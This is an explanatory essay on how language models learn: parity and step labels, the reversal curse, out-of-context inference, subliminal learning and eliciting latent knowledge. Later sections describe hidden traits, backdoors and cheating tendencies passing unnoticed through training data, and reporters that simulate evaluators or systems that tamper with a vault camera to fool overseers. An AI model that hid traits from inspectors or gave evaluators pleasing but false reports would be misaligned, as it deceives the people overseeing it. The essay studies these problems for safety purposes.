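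This framework has since become a standard setting for such questions. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) studies how the number of examples needed grows with the length of the chain, with and without the intermediate steps. *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) does the same for the number of mistakes a learner makes when examples arrive one by one. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) considers learners that see whole chains, and counts their output as wrong if any token is wrong.

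Chains from different people may also follow different orders. For a parity, one person might multiply the relevant bits from left to right and another from right to left. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) reports that transformers can still learn parities when the order varies between examples, and that the data and training time needed grow roughly in proportion to k. The paper also has hardness results for other mixtures of sources, so parity may be an easy case.

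### Easy examples first

Choosing which inputs a network sees first can also help it, without labels for any steps. Suppose bits are again written as 0 and 1, and each of the 100 bits has only a 1 percent chance of being 1. Then the parity of the ten relevant bits is odd in about 9 percent of examples. But when a particular relevant bit is 1, the other nine are probably all 0, so the parity is odd 92 percent of the time. The value of an irrelevant bit doesn't affect how often the parity is odd. Averages therefore reveal the relevant bits one at a time, although the rule and the kind of label are unchanged.

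*Curriculum learning* means presenting examples in a deliberate order, usually from easy to hard. *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities* (2023) analyzes how training on other input distributions first can help a network learn parities on uniformly random bits. In *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* (2023), the dataset mixes dense inputs with a small share of sparse ones, which contain few 1s. If the network trains on the sparse examples first, it can learn the parity. If the two kinds are shuffled together and only 1 percent are sparse, the sparse examples contribute little to each gradient, and learning is about as hard as with dense inputs alone.

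Both orders use the same examples, so the order affects only what ordinary training can extract, as it did with the moves and positions of chess games. A curriculum takes less labeling work than labeling steps because it needs only final answers, but the data must contain suitable easy cases, and someone or something has to identify them.

### Grading answers or grading steps

The same difference arises when people train a model by grading its work. Suppose a model goes through the 100 bits, decides which ones to include, and receives a reward if its final answer is correct. A model that has found nine of the ten relevant bits earns the reward half the time, and so does one that has found none. A model that chooses ten bits at random will choose the right set about once in 17 trillion attempts. A grader who checked each decision could tell the first model which nine were right.

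*When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) finds that learning a parity from rewards for final answers may take exponential time. Other tasks with many steps can be learned this way because each correct choice makes a correct final answer more likely, even if some of the other choices are wrong. Success also depends on the starting model. If earlier training had taught it to choose the right set once in a thousand attempts, rewards for final answers would soon reinforce that choice. This helps explain how developers can train language models successfully on final answers in mathematics and programming. Those models have already been trained on many worked solutions, and partly correct reasoning earns credit on many of the tasks.

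Parity therefore shows that grading final answers can fail even when every grade is correct and there are more than enough grades to determine the rule, though it doesn't show that such grading generally fails. In that situation, collecting more grades of the same kind helps little, but grading the steps can make the task easy. Some evidence also supports grading steps on realistic tasks. Kim and Suzuki cite experiments by Hunter Lightman and colleagues in which models trained on graded steps did significantly better at difficult reasoning problems than models trained on graded answers.

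Step labels are expensive, as Malach notes, and often impractical. Wies and colleagues used a number of labels proportional to the number of bits, and leave open whether a fixed number would give a similar advantage. Their theorem for general computations may require a label for every logical operation, which would be too many to write by hand for a large program.

The teacher also needs to know the steps. To write down the running product, someone must already know which ten bits matter, so the labels pass on the teacher's solution. Many records contain only outcomes, such as whether a patient recovered or a borrower repaid a loan. People also do some things well, such as recognizing a face, without being able to explain how. For an unsolved problem, no one can supply the steps in advance, although a grader may still be able to judge the steps a model proposes.

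## What language models do and do not take from their training text

Finding a parity rule requires combining many bits, but a language model can miss even facts that its training text states outright. It can also learn things that none of its training documents state. Language models learn mainly by predicting each token of a text from the tokens before it, and much of what they can use later depends on what those predictions required.

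### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3 further on facts about invented people, for example, that the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne. For 30 of the facts, every training sentence put the description before the name, and for another 30, the name came first. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. A third set of facts appeared in both orders so that the model could learn that such statements are reversible.

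For facts trained with the description first, the largest GPT-3 model gave the right name 96.7 percent of the time when the question followed the same order, as in "Who is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*?" When it was given the names and asked for the descriptions, it was right 0.1 percent of the time. For facts trained with the name first, it scored 50 percent in the training order and zero in reverse, and it didn't give the correct name a higher probability than a random name from the dataset. Changing the model size, the training settings or using a dataset 13 times as large made no difference.

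GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but when given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33 percent of the time. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name her son. This evidence is weaker because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often GPT-4's training text put the parent first and how often it put the celebrity first.

The training text contained enough information to reverse each statement, since each invented description fitted only one person. The models could also reverse a statement easily when it was in the prompt. But training on "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne" only requires a model to predict the name from the description, not the description from the name.

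Later experiments support this explanation. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks, scored about 80 percent on a reversal task on which Meta's Llama scored zero. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026), Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry tested two training methods that hide parts of a sentence and require the model to restore them. Models trained with these methods scored 86.4 and 45 percent on reversed questions about the invented celebrities. Both scores fell to zero when the researchers never hid the part of each fact that answered the reversed question.

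A simple remedy is to train on text in both directions. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, did this by reversing the word order while keeping names intact. They argue that more ordinary text wouldn't solve the problem, because some facts are so rare that they may appear in only one order on the whole internet.

These remedies may just teach the model the reversal as a second fact. Coda-Forno and colleagues found that the internal states for a fact and its reversal remained far apart, and they found no consistent relation between them using a simple classifier. But the reversal curse may not be an inherent limit of models that predict the next token. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed only the training data and got a billion-parameter model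 to answer half of the reversed questions, compared with almost none before.

### Memorized facts that questions cannot reach

A model can also memorize a fact and still be unable to answer a question about it in either order. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated biographies of 100,000 imaginary people. Each biography gave the person's birth date, birthplace, university, major, employer and place of work in six sentences, always in that order. They trained small transformers on these biographies until the models could reproduce them almost perfectly. Then they fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half of the people and tested them on the other half, where average accuracy was 9.7 percent. Accuracy was highest, at 33 percent, for birth dates, which came right after the name. Larger models and as many as 1,350 passes through the biographies didn't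 solve the problem.

When each person had five biographies with different wordings and sentence orders, accuracy rose to 96.6 percent. Varying only the wording gave 41 percent, and putting the same six sentences in five different orders gave 70 percent.

To find out how the models stored the facts, Allen-Zhu and Li trained probes on the models' internal states at different points in a biography. When the training text had one biography per person, a probe for the employer did no better than guessing until just before the employer's name, when it was almost always right. The model had learned something like "the person with this name, birth date, birthplace, university and major works at Meta", but a question supplies only the name. When the training text had five varied biographies per person, probes could predict nearly all six facts as soon as the model had read the name.

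The models had therefore learned the facts in a form they couldn't use to answer questions. Having the original model recite a person's whole biography would presumably still reveal their employer. Fine-tuning on questions didn't fix this, but mixing questions into the original training did. When Allen-Zhu and Li included questions about half of the people, accuracy on the other half was 86.6 percent, even with only one biography per person. Training on varied biographies of some people also made facts about others easier to retrieve. Allen-Zhu and Li recommend rewriting rare but important documents in several ways before the main training, because fine-tuning may be too late.

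### The same facts in the prompt

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared fine-tuning Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of documents with putting the same documents in its prompt. On multiple-choice questions about Berglund and colleagues' celebrities, the fine-tuned model scored close to zero, well below chance, because it always chose names that had been answers during training. With the documents in its prompt, the model was almost always right.

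The difference was smaller for nonsense statements such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". Fine-tuned models also did better than chance on reversals when other facts in the documents supported the answer. For example, a model that learns that eagles have wings may guess that they are birds even if it has only read "birds include eagles".

Lampinen and colleagues then had a model read the documents and write out reversals and other consequences. Fine-tuning on both the documents and this extra text often worked better than putting the documents in the prompt. The extra text added no mutual information, since the documents already implied it, but it added usable information, as Xu and colleagues' theory allows.

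Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) argue in *Latent learning* that the reversal curse is one case of a broader weakness. Early twentieth-century psychologists found that rats that had explored a maze when they were neither hungry nor thirsty could go straight to the food or water once they needed it. They called this latent learning because the rats had learned something they had no use for at the time.

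Researchers trained a transformer on codebooks, each of which translated 40 symbols into other symbols. The training text included every codebook's full definition, along with example messages in code. For some codebooks, certain symbols never appeared in the messages. The model could recite the definitions of these symbols and could use them when the codebook was in its prompt. Without the codebook in the prompt, it almost always failed to encode messages containing those symbols. In a similar test, the training text contained 20,000 facts and the reversals of all but 200 of them. The model had plenty of evidence that the facts were reversible, but it failed to reverse the remaining 200.

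Adding the relevant training documents to the prompt largely solved both problems. But the researchers chose those documents themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that a model could find them. The model also had to be trained to use a prompt in this way. When no training document contained both a fact and its reversal, accuracy on the missing reversals was only about 12 percent. In maze experiments like the ones with rats, access to past episodes helped agents reach objects that had never been their goal, but the agents still failed often.

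### Facts that no document states

Fine-tuning can work better than a prompt when the evidence for a fact is spread over thousands of examples. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Johannes Treutlein, Dami Choi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and unknown places labeled with names such as "City 50337". The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometers away, and the researchers added errors to the distances. No example gave the unknown place's real name or country. When asked afterwards which city it was, the model gave the correct answer, such as Paris, 56 percent of the time. It could also use the answer without writing out any reasoning, for instance to choose a typical local food.

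In another task, researchers trained models only on the results of individual coin flips, then asked them to estimate each coin's bias. It takes at least 122 flips to tell with 90 percent confidence whether a coin lands heads 70 or 80 percent of the time. The models' answers were often wrong, but the researchers could use the probabilities assigned to each answer to identify the training coin for 22 of 24 fine-tuned GPT-3.5 models. Models trained on a simple function's inputs and outputs could often write its definition and sometimes work out an input from an output.

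GPT-3.5 did worse on every task with up to 200 of the training examples in its prompt than it did after fine-tuning. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since fine-tuning used thousands of examples and the researchers didn't let the model reason in writing about the examples in its prompt.

A model can work out that City 50337 is Paris but can't reverse a sentence. A likely reason is that treating City 50337 as Paris helps the model predict all the distances, so training reinforces it. Recalling the title *Abyssal Melodies* from the name Uriah Hawthorne doesn't help a model predict sentences that always give the title first. The models also already had a lot of knowledge about Paris and only had to connect the new name to it.

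Later work has found that models make similar inferences, though not always reliably. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) taught models facts about fictitious chatbots and then trained them on sample responses from one of them. GPT-4o could infer which chatbot had produced the samples, but the smaller GPT-4o mini could not. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) recounts that a model Jan Betley and colleagues trained to give nineteenth-century names for birds began to behave as if it were living in that century.

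The same process produces false conclusions. *Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuned models learn to associate concepts whether or not one causes the other. If several people in the training text live in the same city and happen to like the same sport, a model may conclude that a new resident likes it too.

### Preferences in lists of numbers

Alex Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a model can learn a preference from seemingly unrelated text, and called this subliminal learning. They used a system prompt (standing instructions that come before a conversation) to tell one model, the teacher, that it loved owls. They then asked it to continue lists of random numbers and discarded any response that contained anything but numbers. They fine-tuned a second copy of the model, the student, on the remaining lists, without the system prompt.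 When they asked the student for its favorite animal, its answer was often owls. The effect occurred mainly when teacher and student started from the same base model, and it also appeared with code and written reasoning.

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with 10,000 number lists per student. They compared each student with a control student trained on lists from a teacher without the special prompt. The largest effect they describe was for a teacher that loved Donald Trump. The control student, a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, named Trump in about 0.06 percent of its answers about politicians, compared with about 78 percent for the student trained on the Trump-loving teacher's numbers.

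The effect varied widely with the animal, the model and the type of data. Numbers from teachers with a preference for elephants, dogs or tigers made Qwen less likely to name those animals. Google's Gemma showed a smaller effect than Qwen, and Mistral's Ministral showed almost none. Lists of chess moves also transmitted preferences, but less strongly. One-digit numbers carried more of the preference than three-digit numbers, though the researchers had expected the opposite.

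A classifier trained to distinguish a panda-loving teacher's lists from control lists gave the panda list the higher score in 53 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. van der Weijden and colleagues conclude that the two sets were not meaningfully separable, but whole datasets may be separable even if single lists are not. If the small difference is real, averaging the classifier's scores over a thousand lists from each source would rank the panda-loving teacher's lists higher about 99 percent of the time, assuming the scores are independent and roughly normally distributed. However, training the classifier requires lists from a teacher already known to love pandas.

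### Why a student can learn more than the text shows

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about a single training step that explains how unrelated outputs can pass on a trait. Suppose teacher and student start with the same weights, and training the teacher changes its weights by a small amount d. Let J be the matrix of the rates at which the model's outputs on the number prompts change with each weight. The teacher's outputs on these prompts then change by about Jd. If the student takes one gradient step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its weights change by

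ηJᵀJd,

where η is the learning rate. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is

d · ηJᵀJd = η‖Jd‖² ≥ 0.

The student therefore never moves in the opposite direction to the teacher, whatever the prompts are about. If d was a small gradient step that increased the teacher's preference for owls, the student's step also slightly increases its own, unless Jd is zero, in which case the change can't be detected from the number prompts.

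For example, suppose a model has two weights, a and b. Its answer to a number prompt is a + b, and its fondness for owls is a. The teacher and student both start with a = 0 and b = 0. Training raises the teacher's a to 1, so its answer to the number prompt becomes 1. The student is then trained only on that answer. Gradient descent raises its two weights equally until they add up to 1, so its a becomes ½, half the teacher's fondness for owls.

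The teacher's answer to a single prompt doesn't show which of its weights changed. Different prompts depend on different combinations of weights, so the answers to many prompts can narrow down the change. The result also depends on the student starting with the same weights as the teacher. If the student had started with a = 3 and b = 0, copying the teacher's answer would have lowered a to 2 and weakened its preference for owls.

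The theorem guarantees a positive overlap only for the first step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that a larger change in the teacher gives the student a clearer signal, but the student may recover a smaller share of it over many steps. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tested longer training on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. The student copied only extra outputs that didn't stand for any digit, but still learned to recognize digits. The overlap stayed weakly positive throughout training and contributed to this result.

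The theorem also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, but in most of the number experiments only its system prompt has. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) help explain these experiments in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that the system prompt acts much like a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to the model's internal state, and that training on the number lists gives the student a similar vector. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote its lists, its students acquired almost none of the preference. Undoing the student's change in the corresponding direction removed more than half of the effect.

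This also helps explain why some preferences don't transfer. For four of the 16 animals, neither adding the vector directly to Qwen nor training it on number lists made it name the animal. Different models represent the same concept with different vectors, which may be why transfer between them is weak.

### When the effect appears

Researchers still disagree about which training settings produce subliminal learning. Most experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. The rank is the number of independent directions in which this addition can change each weight matrix. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights.

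Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, adjusted the learning rate separately for each rank and found that the effect was strongest at the lowest rank. After training on 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named cats as its favorite animal 87 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for a student with all its weights trained. The effect isn't specific to LoRA, because penalizing large weight changes or training on more lists also strengthened it. Feng and colleagues suggest that these restrictions favor simple changes to the model, and that a general liking for cats is a simpler way to fit the numbers than many separate adjustments.

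Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depends on the system prompt. They trained a Qwen student on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using a system prompt that identified the student as ChatGPT. The student mentioned wolves in 97.9 percent of its answers when tested with the same prompt, but in only 0.9 percent when tested with Qwen's default prompt.

Small changes to the data, such as shuffling the numbers within a response, can also destroy the signal (*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, 2026). Ordinary prose can carry a preference too. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a teacher model with a favorite animal paraphrased unrelated sentences, and training a student model on the paraphrases increased its preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points. Only two of the five preferences transferred strongly.

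*Beyond Owls* (2026) found that traits other than preferences can transfer to students, including better letter counting, a backdoor (hidden behavior that a particular input triggers) and a tendency to cheat on tasks. The effect was sensitive to the exact setup, so these experiments show that such transfer can happen but don't show that it is common.

### Inspecting training data

People who inspect training data usually look for text that states or suggests something they don't want a model to learn. *Connecting the Dots* shows why removing every statement of a dangerous fact might not be enough, since a model could infer the fact from what remains. The paper's experiments used specially made datasets and simple facts, and its authors think the models of the time were unlikely to make the much more complex inferences that would matter for safety. Inspectors also can't assume that a model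 will be able to use a fact just because it appears in the training text.

Subliminal learning is harder to inspect for because the relevant information is easier to use with the right model. Blank and colleagues found that adding Qwen's own trait vectors to Qwen improved its predictions of number lists from a Qwen teacher with that trait. Adding the corresponding vectors to OLMo, another open model, worsened its predictions of the same lists. An inspector who has the teacher's base model and suspects a particular system prompt could therefore calculate how much more probable the data are with that prompt than without it. It is hard to know which prompt to try, but *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) offers a tool that searches for a description of the effect.

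Even data that no model wrote can carry a preference. In a method called logit-linear selection, which Feng and colleagues also tested, researchers start with an existing set of paired answers, one marked as better. They keep the pairs for which a system prompt such as "You love owls" would most increase a model's tendency to favor the better answer. Training on these pairs can give a student model the preference described in the prompt, even though the text is unchanged. An inspector would have to examine the selection method as well as the text.

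Using a different base model for the student should reduce the risk but doesn't eliminate it. In a variant called phantom transfer, a teacher with a preference answers ordinary requests, and filters remove any answer that mentions what the teacher prefers. The preference can still pass to students with other base models. Careful reading helps in this case, because people and AI judges can often identify the preference from subtle traces in the answers.

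Developers can also test the student after training, but Nief and colleagues' student that favored wolves would have passed a test that used Qwen's default prompt. Feng and colleagues found that many students answered "Qwen" when asked for their favorite animal in one word, but still mentioned the teacher's favorite animal in response to everyday requests, such as one for a short story.

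## Feedback that cannot tell an honest model from one that imitates its evaluator

The simplest way to find out what a model has learned would be to train it to answer questions honestly and then ask it. But during training, developers can grade only the answers they can check. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) asks whether a model trained this way would also be honest about facts that nobody can check. Latent knowledge is what a model represents or can infer about facts its questioners can't observe, and elicitation is any method of getting the model to reveal it.

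### The diamond and the camera

Their example is a vault that contains a diamond, a camera and machinery too complicated for the owner to operate, so an AI system operates the machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, uses recent camera footage and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. The system searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people.

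Some sequences keep the diamond safe, while others let a thief replace it with a fake or feed the camera a false picture. If the predicted videos look the same, the system has no basis for choosing the sequences that protect the diamond. Extra cameras would make tampering harder, but a powerful enough search might find a way to fool them all.

To predict that the camera will still show a diamond after a theft, the predictor has to take the tampering into account, so its internal calculations contain information about the theft. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a second output, the reporter, which can use those calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People would train the reporter on cases they fully understand, such as those where a weak AI chose the actions and any tampering was obvious, and hope that it also answers honestly in harder cases.

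### Two reporters with the same score

Suppose the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, while people think about objects and places. One possible reporter, the direct translator, converts the predictor's information into people's terms. To report where the diamond is, it finds the points that contain diamond and checks whether they are inside the vault.

Another possible reporter uses only the actions and the predicted video to infer what a person would conclude from them. Christiano and colleagues call it the human simulator. The more general name is evaluation simulator, since the evaluator could also be a machine or a group of people with AI assistants.

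| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | A diamond | "Safe" | "Safe" |
| A clumsy thief takes it | An empty pedestal | "Gone" | "Gone" |
| A thief takes it and fakes the picture perfectly | A diamond | "Gone" | "Safe" |

The training data contain cases like the first two but not the third, because people would label the third incorrectly. Both reporters therefore get a perfect score, and a million more examples of the same kind would leave them tied. Valiant's theorem doesn't help, since it guarantees accuracy only on cases like those in the training data. If the data do include a case that people mislabeled, the evaluation simulator scores better than the direct translator because it reproduces the mistake.

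### Observable and latent variables

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turned this argument into theorems. They represent a training environment as a causal influence diagram, a network of variables in which arrows show what affects what. Chance variables describe the world, decision variables stand for the choices of the AI system (the agent), and a utility variable is the score that training tries to maximize. An arrow from a variable into a decision means that the agent has that variable's value when it decides.

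In the main example, an agent receives weather reports with measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and answers questions about the weather. Sunshine affects the measurements, but no instrument records it. The measurements are observable to the agent, while sunshine is latent, meaning the agent can only infer it. If the developers see only the same reports, sunshine is latent for them too. They can score an answer about temperature by comparing it with the report, but sunshine cannot directly affect the score.

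A variable can be latent for the developers but not for the agent if the agent has an extra sensor. Even when both receive the same data, the agent may interpret them better. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a drone that sends its operator raw laser measurements. The operator can't interpret them, but the drone uses them to judge the shapes and distances of objects.

In their definition, an agent has a policy (a rule for choosing answers) for every possible change to the probabilities in its environment. It is robustly capable if each of these policies gets the highest possible expected score. Suppose the wind gauge jams at zero, the agent learns of this, and the developers check its answers against another weather station. A robustly capable agent would stop repeating "no wind" and estimate the wind from the other measurements and what it knows about the climate.

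### When honest answers are true

A truthful answer is correct, while an honest answer is the one the agent itself considers most probable. If the agent's own model of the world gives probabilities Pr_A, then "Y is y" is an honest answer when

Pr_A(Y = y | what the agent observes) ≥ Pr_A(Y = y′ | what the agent observes)

for every other possible value y′. If a hot, dry report makes the agent 80 percent sure that the sun was shining, "sunny" is the honest answer. If the agent's probabilities are accurate, that answer will be false for one in five such reports.

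An honest answer can be false because the agent lacks information or because its model of the world is wrong. A football referee who trusts linesmen with 99 percent accuracy will sometimes honestly repeat their errors. Another may have perfect linesmen but wrongly believe that someone has bribed them, and so honestly overrule a correct call.

Theorem 4.1 excludes both causes. If the agent's observations fully determine the answer, and the agent is close enough to robustly capable, then its honest answers are exactly the truthful ones. The proof uses Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt's earlier theorem that an agent must have a nearly accurate causal model of its environment if it performs nearly optimally after every change to that environment. When the observations determine the answer, an accurate model gives the true answer a probability of 1. If the agent's probabilities are off by less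 than one half, it still gives the true answer a probability above one half, so its best guess is right.

The theorem holds for almost all environments in which the best policy depends on the probabilities and in which the agent's answer affects nothing else that matters to its score. A system that also acts on the world, like the one in the vault, may not meet the second condition.

If developers could reward answers for being true, even an agent that lacks information would do best by being honest, because it can't do better than to give the answer it considers most probable. But developers can reward only the answers their evaluator judges true.

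### When the evaluator makes mistakes

To analyze this, Friedl and colleagues add the evaluator to the diagram. The evaluator makes its best guess at the right answer from what it can observe, and the agent scores 1 if its answer matches that guess and 0 otherwise.

In their example, an agent learns from a human engineer's labels to predict whether code is correct. If the engineer mislabels a random 5 percent of the programs, the agent still predicts the labels best by predicting whether each program is correct. But if the engineer usually approves programs with a particular subtle fault, an agent that recognizes the fault will predict the label "correct" even though it estimates that the program is faulty. Friedl and colleagues call this a learnable mistake, meaning that, given what the agent can see, the evaluator's most probable verdict differs from the verdict most likely to be true.

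Theorem 5.1 states that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. An agent scores highest by predicting the evaluator's verdict, and a capable agent has a model accurate enough that the agent doesn't believe that verdict. Such an agent can still answer honestly where the evaluator is right.

The theorem covers every robustly capable agent, so developers have no honest one to choose. However, real training doesn't always reach the highest score, and developers can accept a slightly lower score in exchange for other properties. Christiano and colleagues point out that a method that favors the direct translator when the labels are perfect would also favor it when the labels contain few enough errors. They also suggest penalizing only answers that are clearly worse than an alternative, and having an AI critic point out how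 a label might be wrong. Researchers need experiments to determine how well models learn the truth from flawed labels in practice.

### When every training label is right

Theorem 5.2 concerns an evaluator that makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other situations. If the training method does not distinguish among agents that are robustly capable on the training data, it may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

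The proof compares the goal of giving the true answer with the goal of giving the answer the evaluator would believe. In training, the evaluator always believes the true answer, so the same policies are best for both goals. An agent that perfectly matches the evaluator in every situation therefore also tells the truth perfectly in training, and a training method that does not favor one of the best policies over another may produce it. When the evaluator is wrong, this agent gives the wrong answer even though its model of the world is accurate. Friedl and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent remains capable in the new situation but pursues a goal its developers did not intend.

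Suppose the engineer labels 10,000 programs and gets every label right. The labels fit both the rule "approve the program if it works" and the rule "approve the program if the engineer would find no fault in it". The rules disagree only about programs whose faults the engineer would miss, and the training data contain none of those.

This is a problem of underdetermination, which more computing power wouldn't solve. The agents in the theorem already extract everything they can from their observations, and the simulator has the knowledge an honest answer would report. Both rules may be easy to learn, unlike a pseudorandom function, but the feedback doesn't distinguish between them. Correct labels for a few hundred programs that would have fooled the engineer might help.

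### What the theorem assumes

The proof relies mainly on the assumption of indifference. If a method may produce any capable agent, it may produce an evaluation simulator, which is a capable agent. Friedl and colleagues summarize their result as showing that no training strategy based only on feedback about behavior produces an honest agent with certainty. The theorem is narrower, because it covers only indifferent methods, and using feedback about behavior doesn't make a method indifferent. A network's design, its starting weights and the way gradient descent changes them all help determine which of two equally good rules it learns. In subliminal learning, for example, the same number lists had very different effects on different base models.

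The definition of indifference partly allows for this. A method counts as indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could produce either. On this reading, the theorem describes what developers can be certain of, not how likely training is to go wrong. A method that produced an honest agent 99 times out of 100 could still satisfy the assumption if nobody could tell in advance which runs would fail. Most proposed solutions try to remove the assumption by finding a justified preference for honest agents.

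The theorem also assumes that the score depends only on what the developers can observe, but a latent variable can become observable later. Astronomers inferred Neptune's existence and position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and in 1846 Johann Galle saw it through a telescope, one degree from its calculated position. Developers could similarly train on old cases that would have misled an evaluator at the time but whose outcomes are now known. An agent that imitated that evaluator would lose points. This helps only with questions whose answers eventually become known, and an agent might still learn to predict what a better-informed evaluator would say.

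Another assumption is that the agent and the developers share the same set of variables, so a question always refers to something in the agent's model. Christiano and colleagues call the opposite case ontology mismatch and consider it a central difficulty. They imagine people who blame flu on miasma, or bad air, questioning an AI whose model explains flu by viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party because of a virus, "there was miasma" may be the best available translation. If someone poisoned the guests, the same answer would be misleading, although the people asking might see no difference. Christiano and colleagues set most such borderline cases aside and ask only for correct answers to plain questions, such as whether the diamond is in the room. Without shared variables, even defining an honest answer would be harder.

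The last major assumption is that every agent makes the best possible use of its model. If an agent sees a 600-digit product of two primes, the only honest answer under the formal definition is to name the factors, even if the agent cannot practically compute them. For a real system, it would be better to define an honest answer as the one the system considers most probable after using the computation available to it. Theorem 4.1 would then fail for the factoring question, because an honest agent could be wrong about something its observations determine. But the argument for Theorem 5.2 would still work whenever the agent has enough computation available to find both the true answer and the evaluator's answer.

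### Better evaluators

Christiano and colleagues test proposed solutions in a game between a builder, who suggests a training method, and a breaker, who looks for a plausible case in which it would produce a dishonest reporter. One such case is enough to defeat a proposal. The counterexamples therefore show that a method isn't guaranteed to produce an honest reporter, but not how often it would fail.

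The builder can first try to improve the labels. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool other people and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera has 100 software flaws that a person might think of. The operator exploits flaw 9, while an observer checks only flaws 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer would get the label wrong. A reporter that checks for all 100 flaws, using only human concepts, would get it right, but it would still miss an attack that relied on physics no human understands.

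AI assistants could teach people that physics, and people could then label such attacks. But in the worst case, training a predictor takes much less computation than training assistants that can explain everything the predictor has learned. Even people given the best available explanations would then not understand some of what the predictor has learned, and a reporter could imitate those people.

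The builder can also search directly for the change to people's picture of the world that would most improve their predictions. But the best predictive model might contain no concept of a diamond, and people who adopted it might no longer know how to label the diamond's location. Each of these methods helps by making the evaluator right more often, but the condition for Theorem 5.2 still holds unless the evaluator becomes right in every situation the system might create.

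### Preferring simpler or faster reporters

Training can also favor one of two reporters that give the same answers, for example by adding a penalty for complexity to the loss. A direct translator might well be simpler than an evaluation simulator, because it needs only a kind of dictionary from the predictor's terms to human ones, while the simulator has to contain a model of how people reason about the whole scene.

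The breaker replies that the dictionary can grow with the predictor, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to simple rules. Suppose the predictor tracks single cells, while people see only rough totals and think in terms of objects that stand still or move diagonally. To find an object in the grid, the translator must contain the object's exact pattern of cells. If the object has a million cells, that pattern may take a million bits to describe, but a simulator only needs a description of how people expect the object to move.

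A penalty on computing time might work better. The predictor has already computed what happened, so the translator can look up the result, while the simulator has to repeat a person's reasoning from the video. However, if that reasoning is easy for the training questions, it takes a fixed amount of computing time, and looking up results in a huge predictor could take longer. The builder would need training cases that are hard to work out from the video but easy for a reporter that uses the predictor's results. Encrypted messages wouldn't be suitable, since the predictor may not be able to decode them either. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out that such a dataset could be built, and considered this counterexample more hopeful than the earlier ones.

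Another version of the penalty covers all the calculations a reporter relies on, so it depends on when the predictor computes each fact. The predictor may compute that a thief takes the diamond long before it computes the last frame of the video. The translator can then stop at the theft, while the simulator normally has to wait for the video. The breaker imagines a thief who first tampers with the camera and will take the diamond only if nobody can ever notice. Once the tampering has succeeded, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether the thief will take it is still uncertain. A reporter that answers "safe" at that point gets a smaller penalty than one that waits until the predictor has computed whether the diamond is taken.

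The builder could also penalize reporters that work with many predictors. A translator is specific to one predictor and would give nonsense if connected to a different one, whereas a simulator needs only the video and would work with many. But a simulator could avoid the penalty by including a description of the intended predictor and giving nonsense with any other. This adds little complexity if the predictor has a short description, as it would if it consisted mainly of the rules of the Game of Life.

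These counterexamples depend on particular relations between the predictor's size, its complexity and the difficulty of human reasoning. Nobody knows whether those relations hold in real models, so simplicity and speed may still make an honest reporter more likely.

### Checking answers against each other

An evaluation simulator might also be detectable from patterns across many answers. Suppose a thief will take the diamond unless the vault stops the theft. Over a large set of action sequences, the vault stops the theft 1 percent of the time, and 1 percent of the time it tampers with the camera so that nothing looks wrong. Some sequences repeatedly access one spot in the computer's memory. This looks harmless to people, so they still expect 1 percent of these sequences to lead to tampering, but the predictor has learned that 49 percent do.

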